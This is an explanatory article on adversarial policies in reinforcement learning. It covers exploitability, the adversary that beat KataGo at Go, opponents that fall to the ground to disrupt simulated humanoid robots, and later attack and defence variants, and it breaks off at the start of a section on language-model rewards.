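# Adversarial policies: how trained game-playing agents lose to opponents that only make legal moves

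## What an adversarial policy is

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that has been trained against one particular opponent. It uses only legal moves and wins by drawing out that opponent's mistakes, without needing general skill at the game. The best-known case comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by tricking it into losing ring-shaped groups of stones. They then ran their program on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the program with either colour.

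The trained agent under attack is the *victim* (here KataGo), and the opponent trained to beat it is the *adversary*. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) set out the idea a few years before the Go result, using simulated humanoid robots, some of which lost to an opponent that just fell to the ground.

### From two players to one

Gleave and colleagues model the attack as a two-player *Markov game*. The game has a set of states $S$, such as board positions or the joint angles of two robots, and a set of actions for each player, $A_\alpha$ for the adversary and $A_\nu$ for the victim. A transition function $T$ takes the current state and both actions and gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the actions, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. Each player also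 has a reward function, and the game is *zero-sum* if one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. In Go, the reward can be 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Normally both players' policies could change, and that makes such games hard to solve. The attacker's simplification is to freeze the victim. Suppose the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$. The victim draws its own action from $\pi_\nu$, which never changes, and the game moves on according to $T$. From the adversary's side that draw is no different from a die roll somewhere in the environment, so the attacker can average over it and get a new transition function with the victim inside:

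$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

The same averaging works for the reward. What remains is a one-player problem, in which the attacker looks for the policy that maximizes the adversary's expected discounted reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Gleave and colleagues used 0.99, so a win 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

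Even an attacker who knows the rules of the game perfectly may not know $T_\alpha$, because it depends on the victim's policy. The attacker therefore has to learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume a frozen victim, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new faults.

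### Best responses and exploitability

A policy that solves the one-player problem exactly is a *best response* to the victim. The baseline for measuring the damage it does is the *value of the game*. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, this is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee whatever the second does, and the second player can keep the first from averaging more. A pair of policies that achieves this is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player gains by changing policy alone. The victim's *exploitability* is the average amount a best response wins from it beyond that value.

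Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. By symmetry the value of the game is 0. Now take a victim that chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%:

- Always playing rock wins against scissors (0.25) and loses to paper (0.25), for a gain of 0.
- Always playing paper wins against rock (0.50) and loses to scissors (0.25), for a gain of 0.25 a game.
- Always playing scissors wins against paper (0.25) and loses to rock (0.50), for a gain of −0.25.

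No mixture of the three options does better than the best single option, so always playing paper is a best response and the victim's exploitability is 0.25. A player who picks each option a third of the time has exploitability 0, but only ties with our lopsided victim on average. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about an opponent that always plays rock. An equilibrium player is protected against exploitation but does not look for other players' weaknesses.

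In games where the two seats differ, as in Go, where Black moves first, the usual definition averages over both. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give it as

$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

where $J$ is the first player's expected reward. The first term is the most that an attacker in the first seat can win, and the second is the least that an attacker in the second seat can leave to the first player. The value of the game cancels out, which is convenient because nobody has computed it for full-size Go.

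Finding the two best responses exactly requires searching the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states. So researchers train an adversary to stand in for the best response. By definition it cannot do better than the best response, so whatever it wins is a *lower bound* on exploitability. If training against the 50/25/25 player stopped at an adversary that plays paper half the time and rock the other half, that adversary would gain 0.125 a game, which would show only that the true figure is at least 0.125. An adversary stuck on rock would gain nothing, even though the weakness would still be there. A failed attack therefore proves very little, although a successful one does prove that a weakness exists. Researchers still use this method when exact calculation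 is infeasible. For example, *GARIP* (2026), a paper on a new self-play method, reports exact exploitability for small games and trains a fresh opponent against the frozen policy for a larger one.

For KataGo, the bound is close to its maximum. If an adversary plays each colour equally often and wins 97% of its games, it gains an average of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 per game, out of a possible 1.

Timbers and colleagues observe that programs of very different strength can get the same score on that number. A strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance at how much training it takes. Wang and colleagues track how much computation an attack uses for a related reason. Otherwise, training KataGo for longer, or letting a copy of it think for longer, would count as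 an attack on KataGo.

### Telling an exploit from plain strength

An opponent trained with little compute may win just because someone has found a more efficient way to train a strong Go player. Wang and colleagues say that they would hesitate to call that an attack. They look for evidence of *non-transitivity*, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A.

The rock-paper-scissors victim is part of such a loop. Let A always play paper, let B be the 50/25/25 player, and let C always play scissors. A beats B by an average of 0.25 a game. B beats C by the same margin, since its rocks win half the time and its papers lose a quarter of the time. C beats A every game, so A's advantage over B doesn't show that A is a strong player. In Go, A is the adversary, B is KataGo and C is a human novice. The novice's win over the adversary suggests that the adversary didn't beat KataGo through superior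 general skill.

One weakness in this evidence is that the adversary chooses its moves using a model of its opponent, and in the games against humans that model was still KataGo. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better model of humans would not have helped much, because their adversaries carried over poorly even from one version of KataGo to another. That seems likely, but they did not test it.

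The loop was a surprise because Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, seems to have a clear order of strength among players. Professionals reliably beat amateurs, and Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and co-workers (2020) that real-world games become more transitive as players get better.

### How programs like KataGo choose a move

KataGo contains a neural network with two outputs. The *policy network* gives a probability for each possible next move. The *value network* estimates the chance of winning from the current position. (In KataGo they share most of their layers, but it is easier to think of them as two.)

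The policy network can play on its own. Usually, however, the program first looks ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It starts from the current position $x$ and walks down the tree. On its own turns it steps to the child position $c$ with the highest score

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, \hat\pi(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}$$

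Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the value network's estimates over $c$ and everything already explored below it, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $S$ is the number of positions explored so far from a given point down, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with high value estimates. The second favours moves that the policy network rates as probable but the search has explored little. On the opponent's turns the program subtracts the second term and takes the lowest score, on the assumption that the opponent wants the opposite result. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the value network evaluates it and the program updates the averages above it. After a set number of walks, the program picks its move at random, heavily weighted towards the one it explored most.

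The number of positions that the search examines per move is its number of *visits*, and it is the usual measure of how hard a program is thinking. Wang and colleagues estimate what visits are worth on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss:

| KataGo's search per move | Estimated Elo | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | about 2,740 | weak professional |
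| 8 visits | about 3,060 | top 500 in the world |
| 512 visits | about 4,500 | over 600 points above the best player |

By the same estimate, KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits up. These figures come from chaining the results of matches between different programs, which only works if strength is transitive. That assumption probably holds among ordinary opponents, but it fails for an adversary.

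Even with search, the networks' errors can do harm, because both terms in the formula come from the networks. A line of play gets few visits if the policy network gives it a low probability and the value network gives it a low value, even if the outcome of the game depends on that line.

### Self-play and its missing guarantee

KataGo learned by *self-play*, which means playing games against itself and training on them. Training adjusts the policy network towards the moves that the search favoured, and the value network towards predicting the games' actual results. The improved networks then play the next batch of games.

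People hoped that this would produce robust players because the learner faces an opponent that is playing to win throughout training. Any exploit that is easy to find should cause losses, and training should then remove it. Go looks like an especially favourable case, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) lists some of the reasons: Go programs are far above human level on average, the game is adversarial by nature, and there is no basic trade-off between playing well normally and playing well under attack.

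A theorem about *fictitious play*, an idealized relative of self-play from the 1950s, also supports this hope. Each round of fictitious play computes a best response to the average of all earlier policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of that average goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

Practical self-play drops most of the theorem's conditions. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, not to the latest one, which is what developers typically release. Each round also requires a best response, but finding one in a large game is an entire reinforcement-learning problem, so developers take small improvement steps against current or recent copies instead. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can go wrong. A learner that always switches to the best reply to its latest policy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each policy loses every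 game to the next.

Go has no hidden or simultaneous moves, so a perfect player could be completely predictable, and a cycle like that is not inevitable. But the game is much too large for perfect play, and Gleave and colleagues describe how self-play may instead settle into a *local* equilibrium, where no small change to either player's policy helps but a very different opponent would win easily. An adversary trained from a random network is likely to start far from those policies.

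How bad ordinary self-play is remains debatable. Rudolph and colleagues calculated exact exploitability for five games with hidden information (a version of liar's dice, plus variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves). Over some 7,000 training runs, well-tuned self-play with generic learning methods did at least as well as algorithms based on fictitious play and related methods. Self-play also has theoretical support. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and co-workers that one of these generic methods gets close to a Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. That guarantee is useful for small games, but not for a game with $10^{172}$ states.

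### What the attacker can see and touch

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim. With *white-box* access, the attacker can read the victim's weights and internal activations. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only the victim's actions. Gleave and colleagues worked this way, with no limit on the number of games. With *gray-box* access, which Wang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the attacker can run the victim's network on any input but cannot read its weights. This helps a lot in a game like Go, because the adversary's tree search can use the network to predict the victim's moves in positions that have not yet occurred. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers chose to limit themselves to gray-box access.

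An attacker who edits the victim's input, such as by adding noise to chosen pixels of a camera image, can change what the victim perceives without changing the world. An attacker limited to legal actions has to change the world itself, which the victim still perceives correctly. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot delete a building from its camera feed.

### The rules of Go

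Most of the detailed evidence comes from Go, and you need only a few rules to follow it. The rules below come from Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* and are close to the ones computer programs use.

In Go, Black and White take turns either placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 by 19 grid or passing. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*. If the opponent fills that last liberty, the group is captured and comes off the board. No move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board, since otherwise the players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

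A group's survival usually depends on its *eyes*, the empty spaces it encloses. An opposing stone that fills a one-point eye has no liberties, so it is removed immediately unless it takes the group's last liberty and captures the group. A group with two separate eyes is therefore alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group is dead if it cannot escape capture against correct play, even if its stones are still on the board. KataGo's published rules also define a stricter kind of living group, the *pass-alive* group, which the opponent could not capture even if its owner passed on every turn.

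Two passes in a row end the game. Under *area scoring*, each player counts their stones on the board plus the empty points that connect only to their colour. White gets extra points for moving second, 6.5 in Wang and colleagues' main matches.

Human players normally agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. In Wang and colleagues' matches, a computer scored the board and first removed only stones inside an opponent's pass-alive groups. Any other dead stone still counted for its owner. It could also prevent the opponent from scoring all the empty space around it, because those points connected to both colours.

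## Simulated humanoids beaten by an opponent that falls to the ground

The first adversarial policies came from simulated sports matches between robots. Gleave and colleagues attacked robots that a team at OpenAI had already trained and published. Gleave explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that, because of this, nobody could blame the results on the attackers training their own victims badly.

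### The games and the victims

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built the games to show that competition alone could teach robots complex movements. They used two kinds of body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The humanoid has 17 motorized joints and has to keep its balance all the time. The "ant" has eight motorized joints and, despite its name, four legs. Gleave and colleagues attacked victims in four games:

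- **You Shall Not Pass.** Two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line behind the blocker, and the blocker wins if the runner never gets there.
- **Kick and Defend.** This is a penalty shootout between humanoids. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, as long as it has stayed near the goal.
- **Sumo Humans.** Two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen. If time runs out, the match is a draw.
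- **Sumo Ants.** The rules are the same, but both players have ant bodies.

At every time step, each policy receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the forces on its body and the positions of the opponent's joints, all as numbers rather than camera images. It then chooses how to drive its joints. A victim that fails therefore has correct information about its opponent but responds badly to it.

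Bansal and colleagues trained the victims by self-play for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). After each batch of games, PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and limits how much each update can change the policy. For the first 10–15% of training, the robots also earned small rewards for basics such as standing up and moving forward. After that, rewards depended only on the result of the game. When each robot always faced the newest version of its opponent, one side tended to pull ahead early and the other never recovered, so Bansal and colleagues picked opponents at random from older versions.

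In the original scoring, a blocker that kept the runner out earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end, but 0 if it was on the ground. A successful goalkeeper got a bonus of 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for staying on its feet, which Bansal and colleagues added to make the defending look more realistic. The victims therefore practised against opponents that were rewarded for staying upright, and probably saw few skilful opponents lying down. This only partly explains the runner's failures, because it lost 1,000 points whenever it failed to arrive, and so had just as much incentive to get past a blocker on the ground as one that was standing.

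### Training the adversary

Gleave and colleagues froze one victim at a time and trained a new, randomly initialized network against it, also with PPO. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Its training ran for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had received, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The researchers trained five adversaries per victim, kept the best one because a single success is enough, and tested it over 1,000 games.

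Gleave told Filan that he had expected the plain win-or-lose reward to fail, and that his co-author Michael Dennis was stubborn enough to keep trying it. A new network moves its joints more or less at random, and a randomly moving blocker beats the runner less than 1% of the time, so the adversary has very few wins to learn from at the start of training. Bansal and colleagues had added their early rewards for standing and walking to get around this problem.

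The team also tried the seemingly easier route of training one of OpenAI's normal opponents further against the frozen victim. That opponent already won a good share of its games, but the extra training brought no improvement. Gleave interprets this as a sign that self-play had settled into a local equilibrium.

### Winning without playing

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games, while a normal blocker won 47% against the same runner. The adversary fell down, twisted its limbs into odd positions and never stood up, and the runner lost its balance even though nothing was in its way.

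MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a game in which the adversarial goalkeeper drops down and wiggles its legs instead of trying to stop the ball. The striker then dances sideways, stamps its feet, waves an arm and falls over.

This table gives the win rates that Gleave and colleagues reported for one victim in each humanoid game, next to the range for opponents that moved at random or not at all:

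| Game | Adversary | Normal opponent | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 47% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 93% | 80% | up to 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 63% | 71% | under 1% |

The adversary's 93% win rate in Kick and Defend is limited evidence of an exploit. The kicker lost most of its games to a normal goalkeeper and often failed to score even when the goalkeeper did nothing, so a perfect goalkeeper might also win 93% of the time. Better evidence is that the adversary won without defending the goal.

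In the games You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, the adversary played the side that wins by default, so it only had to make the victim malfunction. Gleave told Filan that the team tried an adversarial kicker in early experiments. It seemed to work less well, and they didn't go back to it after improving their method. He suspected that an effective one exists but would be much harder to train, because it would have to disable the goalkeeper and then get up and score.

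A player that falls in Sumo Humans loses the match, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell in about 87% of its matches while trying to tackle it. The adversary won about 63% and 44% of its matches against the other two, which was worse than normal opponents did. It's still odd that a wrestler that only kneels comes anywhere near the normal win rate. A rule change may have helped a little. If a player fell before its opponent touched it, Bansal and colleagues had called the match a draw, whereas Gleave and colleagues counted it as a win for the opponent.

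In Sumo Ants, the attack mostly failed, with a win rate of at most 12%.

Another group repeated the experiments and found the same overall pattern. Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that adversaries won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans the three adversaries won 70%, 12% and 36%, so success there depends heavily on the victim. Ant victims did about as well against the adversaries as against an opponent that moved at random or lay still.

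### Why the victims fail

Strangeness alone doesn't explain why an opponent writhing on the floor beat the victims in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. Opponents that moved randomly or stayed still were also far from anything those victims had met late in training, and a randomly moving robot looks rather like the adversary to a human viewer, but both kinds won under 1% of games. The kickers are a partial exception, since some of them couldn't cope with a goalkeeper that lay still.

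Gleave and colleagues then tested whether the adversary was winning by physically getting in the way. They built a *masked* runner, which has the same network as the original but is given a fixed, typical starting position for the opponent instead of the opponent's real position. If the adversary were winning by obstruction, masking should have made the runner lose more often. The masked runner instead beat the adversary in 99% of games, up from 14% for the original runner.

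The blindfold makes the runner weaker against a normal blocker, which won 78% of its games against the masked runner, compared with 47% against the runner that could see. The results form another non-transitive loop: the masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the ordinary runner, the ordinary runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. Gleave and colleagues contrast the runner, which does much better against this adversary when masked, with an ideal Bayesian decision-maker, for whom extra information never has negative value.

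The Safe RL Team got the same result in You Shall Not Pass, but its masked victims did badly in the other games. The difference may be due to how the two groups coded the mask. If a policy receives the opponent's position relative to its own, freezing that value makes the opponent appear to move with the victim. The Safe RL Team did not correct for this, but says Gleave and colleagues did. Until someone repeats the test with that correction, the evidence from masking is strongest for You Shall Not Pass.

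In a third test, the researchers recorded the activations (the values of the network's internal units) in a victim's network while it played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them. They then used the model to calculate how probable the activations from other games were. The activations from games against the adversary were the least probable of any opponent's, and they varied more from one time step to the next than those from normal games.

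This shows that the victim's network was in an unusual state, but it doesn't explain the losses. The victim's activations were only slightly more probable against the random opponent than against the adversary, yet the random blocker hardly ever won. So it must matter *which* unusual state the adversary pushes the victim into. Improbability is also an unreliable signal for the defence that Gleave and colleagues suggest, which is to switch to a cautious policy when improbable activations appear. In Sumo Humans, even some normal opponents produced activations as improbable as the random opponent did, so this defence would raise false alarms.

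Nobody has traced the failure step by step. Gleave's best guess, as he told Filan, is that a victim learns through self-play to use any cue that helps against its usual opponent. For example, if the way a goalkeeper is facing predicts which way it will dive, the kicker might learn to step to the other side, taking a bigger step the more the goalkeeper turns. A goalkeeper that twists far beyond the normal range would then trigger such a large step that the kicker falls over. *Defending against adversarial policies in reinforcement learning*, a write-up of an internship project on You Shall Not Pass, suggests that the runner may partly rely on its opponent's pose to keep its own balance, because the network's input doesn't label which numbers describe its own body and which describe the opponent's.

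A much simpler experiment makes this kind of explanation more plausible. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked around on the far side of a road that neither could cross. The human's position did not affect the task, so the robot could have ignored it. During training, the human took random steps, and the robot learned to earn close to the maximum reward of 6. Lim and Soh then trained the human to lower the robot's reward. The human learned to loiter near the edge of the map, which made the robot stop on the way to the second box and stay there for the rest of the episode. In the worst case, the robot's average reward dropped by 126%, to below zero.

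Lim and Soh found that the robot's network had never stopped using the inputs for the human's position. The human in training changed direction at every step and rarely reached the edge, so the robot had little training with someone standing there. They repeated the training with a human who walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning, and the robots averaged at least 5.27 against every adversary. The new networks still used the human's position. Lim and Soh think these robots had learned to respond correctly to a wider range of positions, but they haven't tested this. Their robots were easier victims than OpenAI's because they had trained next to someone wandering at random, not against an opponent trying to win.

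### Does a more complicated body make attack easier?

Image classifiers are more vulnerable when their inputs have more dimensions, and Gleave and colleagues expected the same of victims facing adversarial policies. Each joint the adversary can move gives it another way to put the victim in a situation that training never covered. To test their expectation, they compared the two sumo games. The adversary controls 24 of the victim's inputs in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. Its win rates ranged from about 44% to 87% in Sumo Humans and were no higher than 12% in Sumo Ants.

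That fits the hypothesis, but ants and humanoids differ in more than the number of inputs. An ant has four legs and a low centre of gravity, and it stays up even if it applies the same constant force to every joint. A humanoid is always close to falling, so confusing it for half a second may be enough to win, whereas a confused ant would stay upright. Gleave acknowledged this problem when he spoke to Filan, who suggested a match between an ant adversary and a humanoid victim. Gleave liked the idea, but OpenAI hadn't trained any victims for such a match.

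Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used Simple Push, a game in which two players move around on a plane with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. The standard attack found no adversarial policy in this game. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which each player could send its opponent one of 50 meaningless symbols at a time. The symbols had no effect on movement or scoring, but they gave each player many more inputs that its opponent could control. With the channel, an adversary in the defender's role scored almost twice as much as the normal self-play defender. An adversary in the aggressor's role gained very little, even after twice as much training as the victim had received.

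Extra inputs seem to help the attacker, and this time the result wasn't confounded by a change of body. The difference between the two roles suggests that how much the victim depends on watching its opponent also matters. An attacker doesn't always need many inputs. Czempin and Gleave successfully attacked some victims in a simple game of laser tag without adding a channel, and Lim and Soh's human controlled little more than its own two coordinates. The number of dimensions is probably a rough proxy for how much of the opponent's possible behavior was missing from the victim's training.

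### Retraining the victim

Blindfolding is impractical for a robot that sometimes has to deal with real opponents. A more realistic defence, described by Gleave (2020) in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, is to train the runner further against the adversary that beats it. A runner that practises only against the adversary learns to win those games but forgets how to play a normal blocker, so the researchers trained it for another 20 million time steps with half of the games against each. The adversary's win rate fell from 86% to 11%, and the retrained runner did only slightly worse than before against normal opponents.

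Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runner and repeated the whole attack. They report that the new adversary won 88% of its games, so measured by win rate the defence had achieved nothing. But the new adversary won by physically tripping the runner, whereas the old one had flailed about at a distance. Gleave takes this as a sign that the runner had become meaningfully more robust, while allowing that it may have other weaknesses nobody has found yet.

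The new adversary trips the runner, which is a sensible way to play as a blocker. It also won 76% of its games against the original runner, which it had never trained against. The normal blocker won only 47%, so the new adversary may simply have been a better blocker than the ones OpenAI's self-play produced. In that case, it's less clear that it counts as an adversarial policy. But its wins also mean that hundreds of millions of time steps of self-play had left the runner open to a fairly ordinary tactic.

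*Defending against adversarial policies in reinforcement learning*, an internship project, continued this back-and-forth for many more rounds. It trained the adversary and the runner in turn, freezing one while the other learned, and included a normal blocker in half of the games. With one adversary at a time, the results stabilized, but longer training phases didn't make the runner more robust. When the runner had to face five adversaries as well as the normal blocker, it generally lost. The write-up attributes this to a single network having to deal with six opponents, each with a network as large as its own. During training, the adversaries learned new tricks, such as doing the splits, dropping onto their backs and knocking the runner over with a hand.

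The project also counted how often the two robots touched, to separate two kinds of win. One group of adversaries won through contact that made the runner trip and fall, while another won without touching the runner. The counts pool runners from all stages of training, so we can't tell from them whether the later runners were still losing to opponents that never touched them. Czempin and Gleave had more success with a larger set of opponents, as new attacks on their laser-tag players took longer to succeed.

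### Weak victims or a strong attack

Researchers still use these games as test cases, for example in the attack paper *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the defence paper *PolicyGuard* (2026). It's debatable how far results from them apply to more capable agents. Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives two competing explanations for the original results: the attack is strong, or the victims were just stupid.

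There is some evidence that the victims lost because they were poor players. The kickers often failed to score against a goalkeeper that didn't move, and the runner lost to ordinary tripping. OpenAI's robots were state of the art in 2017, but Gleave told Filan that their skill at soccer was limited. Still, they coped with random opponents in most of the games, and one stayed on its feet when the OpenAI team pushed it with random forces, so they weren't fragile in general. Testing a victim of undisputed skill would settle the question better than testing more humanoids. In the 2020 interview, Gleave said he suspected that a neural network playing Go without tree search would also be vulnerable. He expected tree search to make the attack much harder, because the adversary would have to keep fooling a program that could look ahead to the consequences of its mistakes.

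## Later attacks on simulated robots: changing what the attacker optimizes

The original attack by Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for winning, which did not indicate where the victim was weak. Several groups have since given the adversary a more informative objective, while still letting it control only its own actions. Others have made it a bystander or a teammate instead of an opponent.

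### Rewarding changes in the victim's behaviour

Attacks on image classifiers look for a tiny change to a picture that causes a large change in the output. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to an opponent's movements. Their adversary still tries to win, but it also earns a bonus if moving differently would barely change what the victim sees and greatly change what the victim does. It maximizes

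$$L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda_t \left( \lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert_1 \right)$$

The first term is the usual PPO objective for winning. In the bracket, $o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are the victim's next observation and action in a recorded game, and the hats mark what they would have been if the adversary had moved differently.

The attacker estimates the terms with hats by training two networks on recorded games. One predicts the victim's next observation, and the other imitates the victim's policy. This requires the victim's observations as well as its actions, which is slightly more than black-box access. Wu and colleagues consider this access realistic because both players observe the same scene. Using the victim's real network instead of the imitation barely changed the results.

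The weight $\lambda_t$ is high when the victim's action depends mainly on its opponent. To calculate it, the attacker scales the imitated victim's inputs that describe the opponent by their estimated importance and blanks out the rest. If $I_t$ is the resulting change in the action, then $\lambda_t = 1/(1+I_t)$.

The new adversaries won about 60% of their games on average in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 50% for the original method, and 100% in simulated Pong, compared with 90%. The timing of the bonus seems to matter most. With a constant weight, the adversaries did no better than the original attack, and with randomly generated importance scores they won only about 40%.

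The 50% baseline is well below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the same game, but they kept the best of five adversaries, whereas Wu and colleagues averaged over eight training runs. The new objective therefore makes a good result more likely in any one run, but this comparison doesn't show that it can beat the original method's best run.

### Lowering the victim's reward

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, questioned the assumption that the games are zero-sum. Their adversary maximizes the difference between the two players' expected rewards:

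$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \left( V^\alpha(s) - V^\nu(s) \right)$$

Here $V^\alpha$ and $V^\nu$ are the adversary's and the victim's expected total discounted rewards from state $s$. In a zero-sum game $V^\nu = -V^\alpha$, so the expression is twice the original objective and has the same optimum, but in other games the two objectives can differ a lot. To use the new objective, the attacker must know the victim's reward at every step, which Guo and colleagues say a player can usually work out from the result and visible statistics.

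Draws make the sumo games non-zero-sum. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, but both players get −1,000 for a draw. An adversary that maximizes only its own points therefore has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss. If it instead maximizes its own points minus the victim's, a win is worth 2,000, a draw 0 and a loss −2,000, so it does have a reason to prefer a draw to a loss.

In Sumo Ants, the new adversary learned to jump to the ground without touching its opponent, which the rules counted as a draw. It won or drew about 88% of its matches. Blindfolding the victim made almost no difference, so the adversary was not confusing the victim. The trick is legal, but it exploits the scoring rule rather than an error by the victim, so it's a stretch to call it an adversarial policy.

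Guo and colleagues also attacked an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight. They trained the victim themselves, and it won more than 94% of its games against the game's built-in bots. Adversaries trained with the new objective beat it in 98% of games, compared with 31% for the original attack. The original objective does little to hold the victim back because agents in this game also earn rewards during play, and one player can earn more of them without the other earning less.

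It's less clear that the StarCraft adversary wins by exploiting errors. When Guo and colleagues hid the adversary from the victim, the victim still lost 76% of its games. Hiding the original attack's adversary made the victim almost unbeatable, so the victim could still play reasonably well without seeing its opponent. Hurting the other side's economy and army is also ordinary good play in StarCraft, so the new objective may simply have produced a stronger player.

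### Predicting the victim's next action

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, kept the objective of Guo and colleagues but gave the adversary an extra input. They trained an imitator to copy the victim, and the adversary sees the imitator's guess $\tilde a_\nu$ about the victim's next action before choosing its own. Its policy becomes $\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s, \tilde a_\nu)$, and it maximizes

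$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( r_\alpha(s_t) - r_\nu(s_t) \right)\right]$$

where $r_\alpha$ and $r_\nu$ are the two players' rewards at each step. (The later attack on KataGo also uses a model of the victim, but inside a tree search.)

The imitator is trained to behave so much like the victim that a second network, trained to tell them apart, cannot. Early in training there are few games to copy, so Bui and colleagues also tested an enhanced imitator that gets a higher reward when the adversary does badly, which makes it play somewhat better than the victim.

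The table shows win rates from their comparison of the three methods, using the enhanced imitator. Figures in brackets include draws.

| Game | Normal opponent | Original attack | Also lowers victim's reward | Also predicts victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
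| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

Prediction helped most in Sumo Humans, where the adversary learned to kneel steadily on both knees and dodge. It added nothing in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, every attack won less often than a normal opponent, and the two newer attacks mostly played for draws.

The figures for the original attack are again much lower than those Gleave and colleagues published. One likely reason is the choice of victim. Guo and colleagues had deliberately picked the victims that did best against the original attack, and Bui and colleagues say they followed the earlier experimental settings. The table is useful for comparing the methods, but it doesn't show that the newer ones would beat the original's published results.

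Bui and colleagues also blindfolded the *adversary*, by setting its inputs about the victim to zero. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut a normal blocker's win rate from 38% to 1%. The win rate of the original attack's adversary fell only from 56% to 48%, and that of the adversary that also lowers the victim's reward fell from 68% to 65%. These adversaries hardly need to watch the runner, which makes sense if a strange pose on the floor is enough to disrupt the runner.

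In Sumo Humans, by contrast, blindfolding cut the win rate of the adversary without an imitator from 36% to 1%, but that of the adversary with one only from 72% to 66%. The second adversary wasn't completely blind, though, because it still received predictions of the victim's actions. In Kick and Defend, every win rate stayed the same to the percentage point, even the normal goalkeeper's, which is suspicious and may mean the blindfold didn't work in that game.

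### Letting language models write the reward

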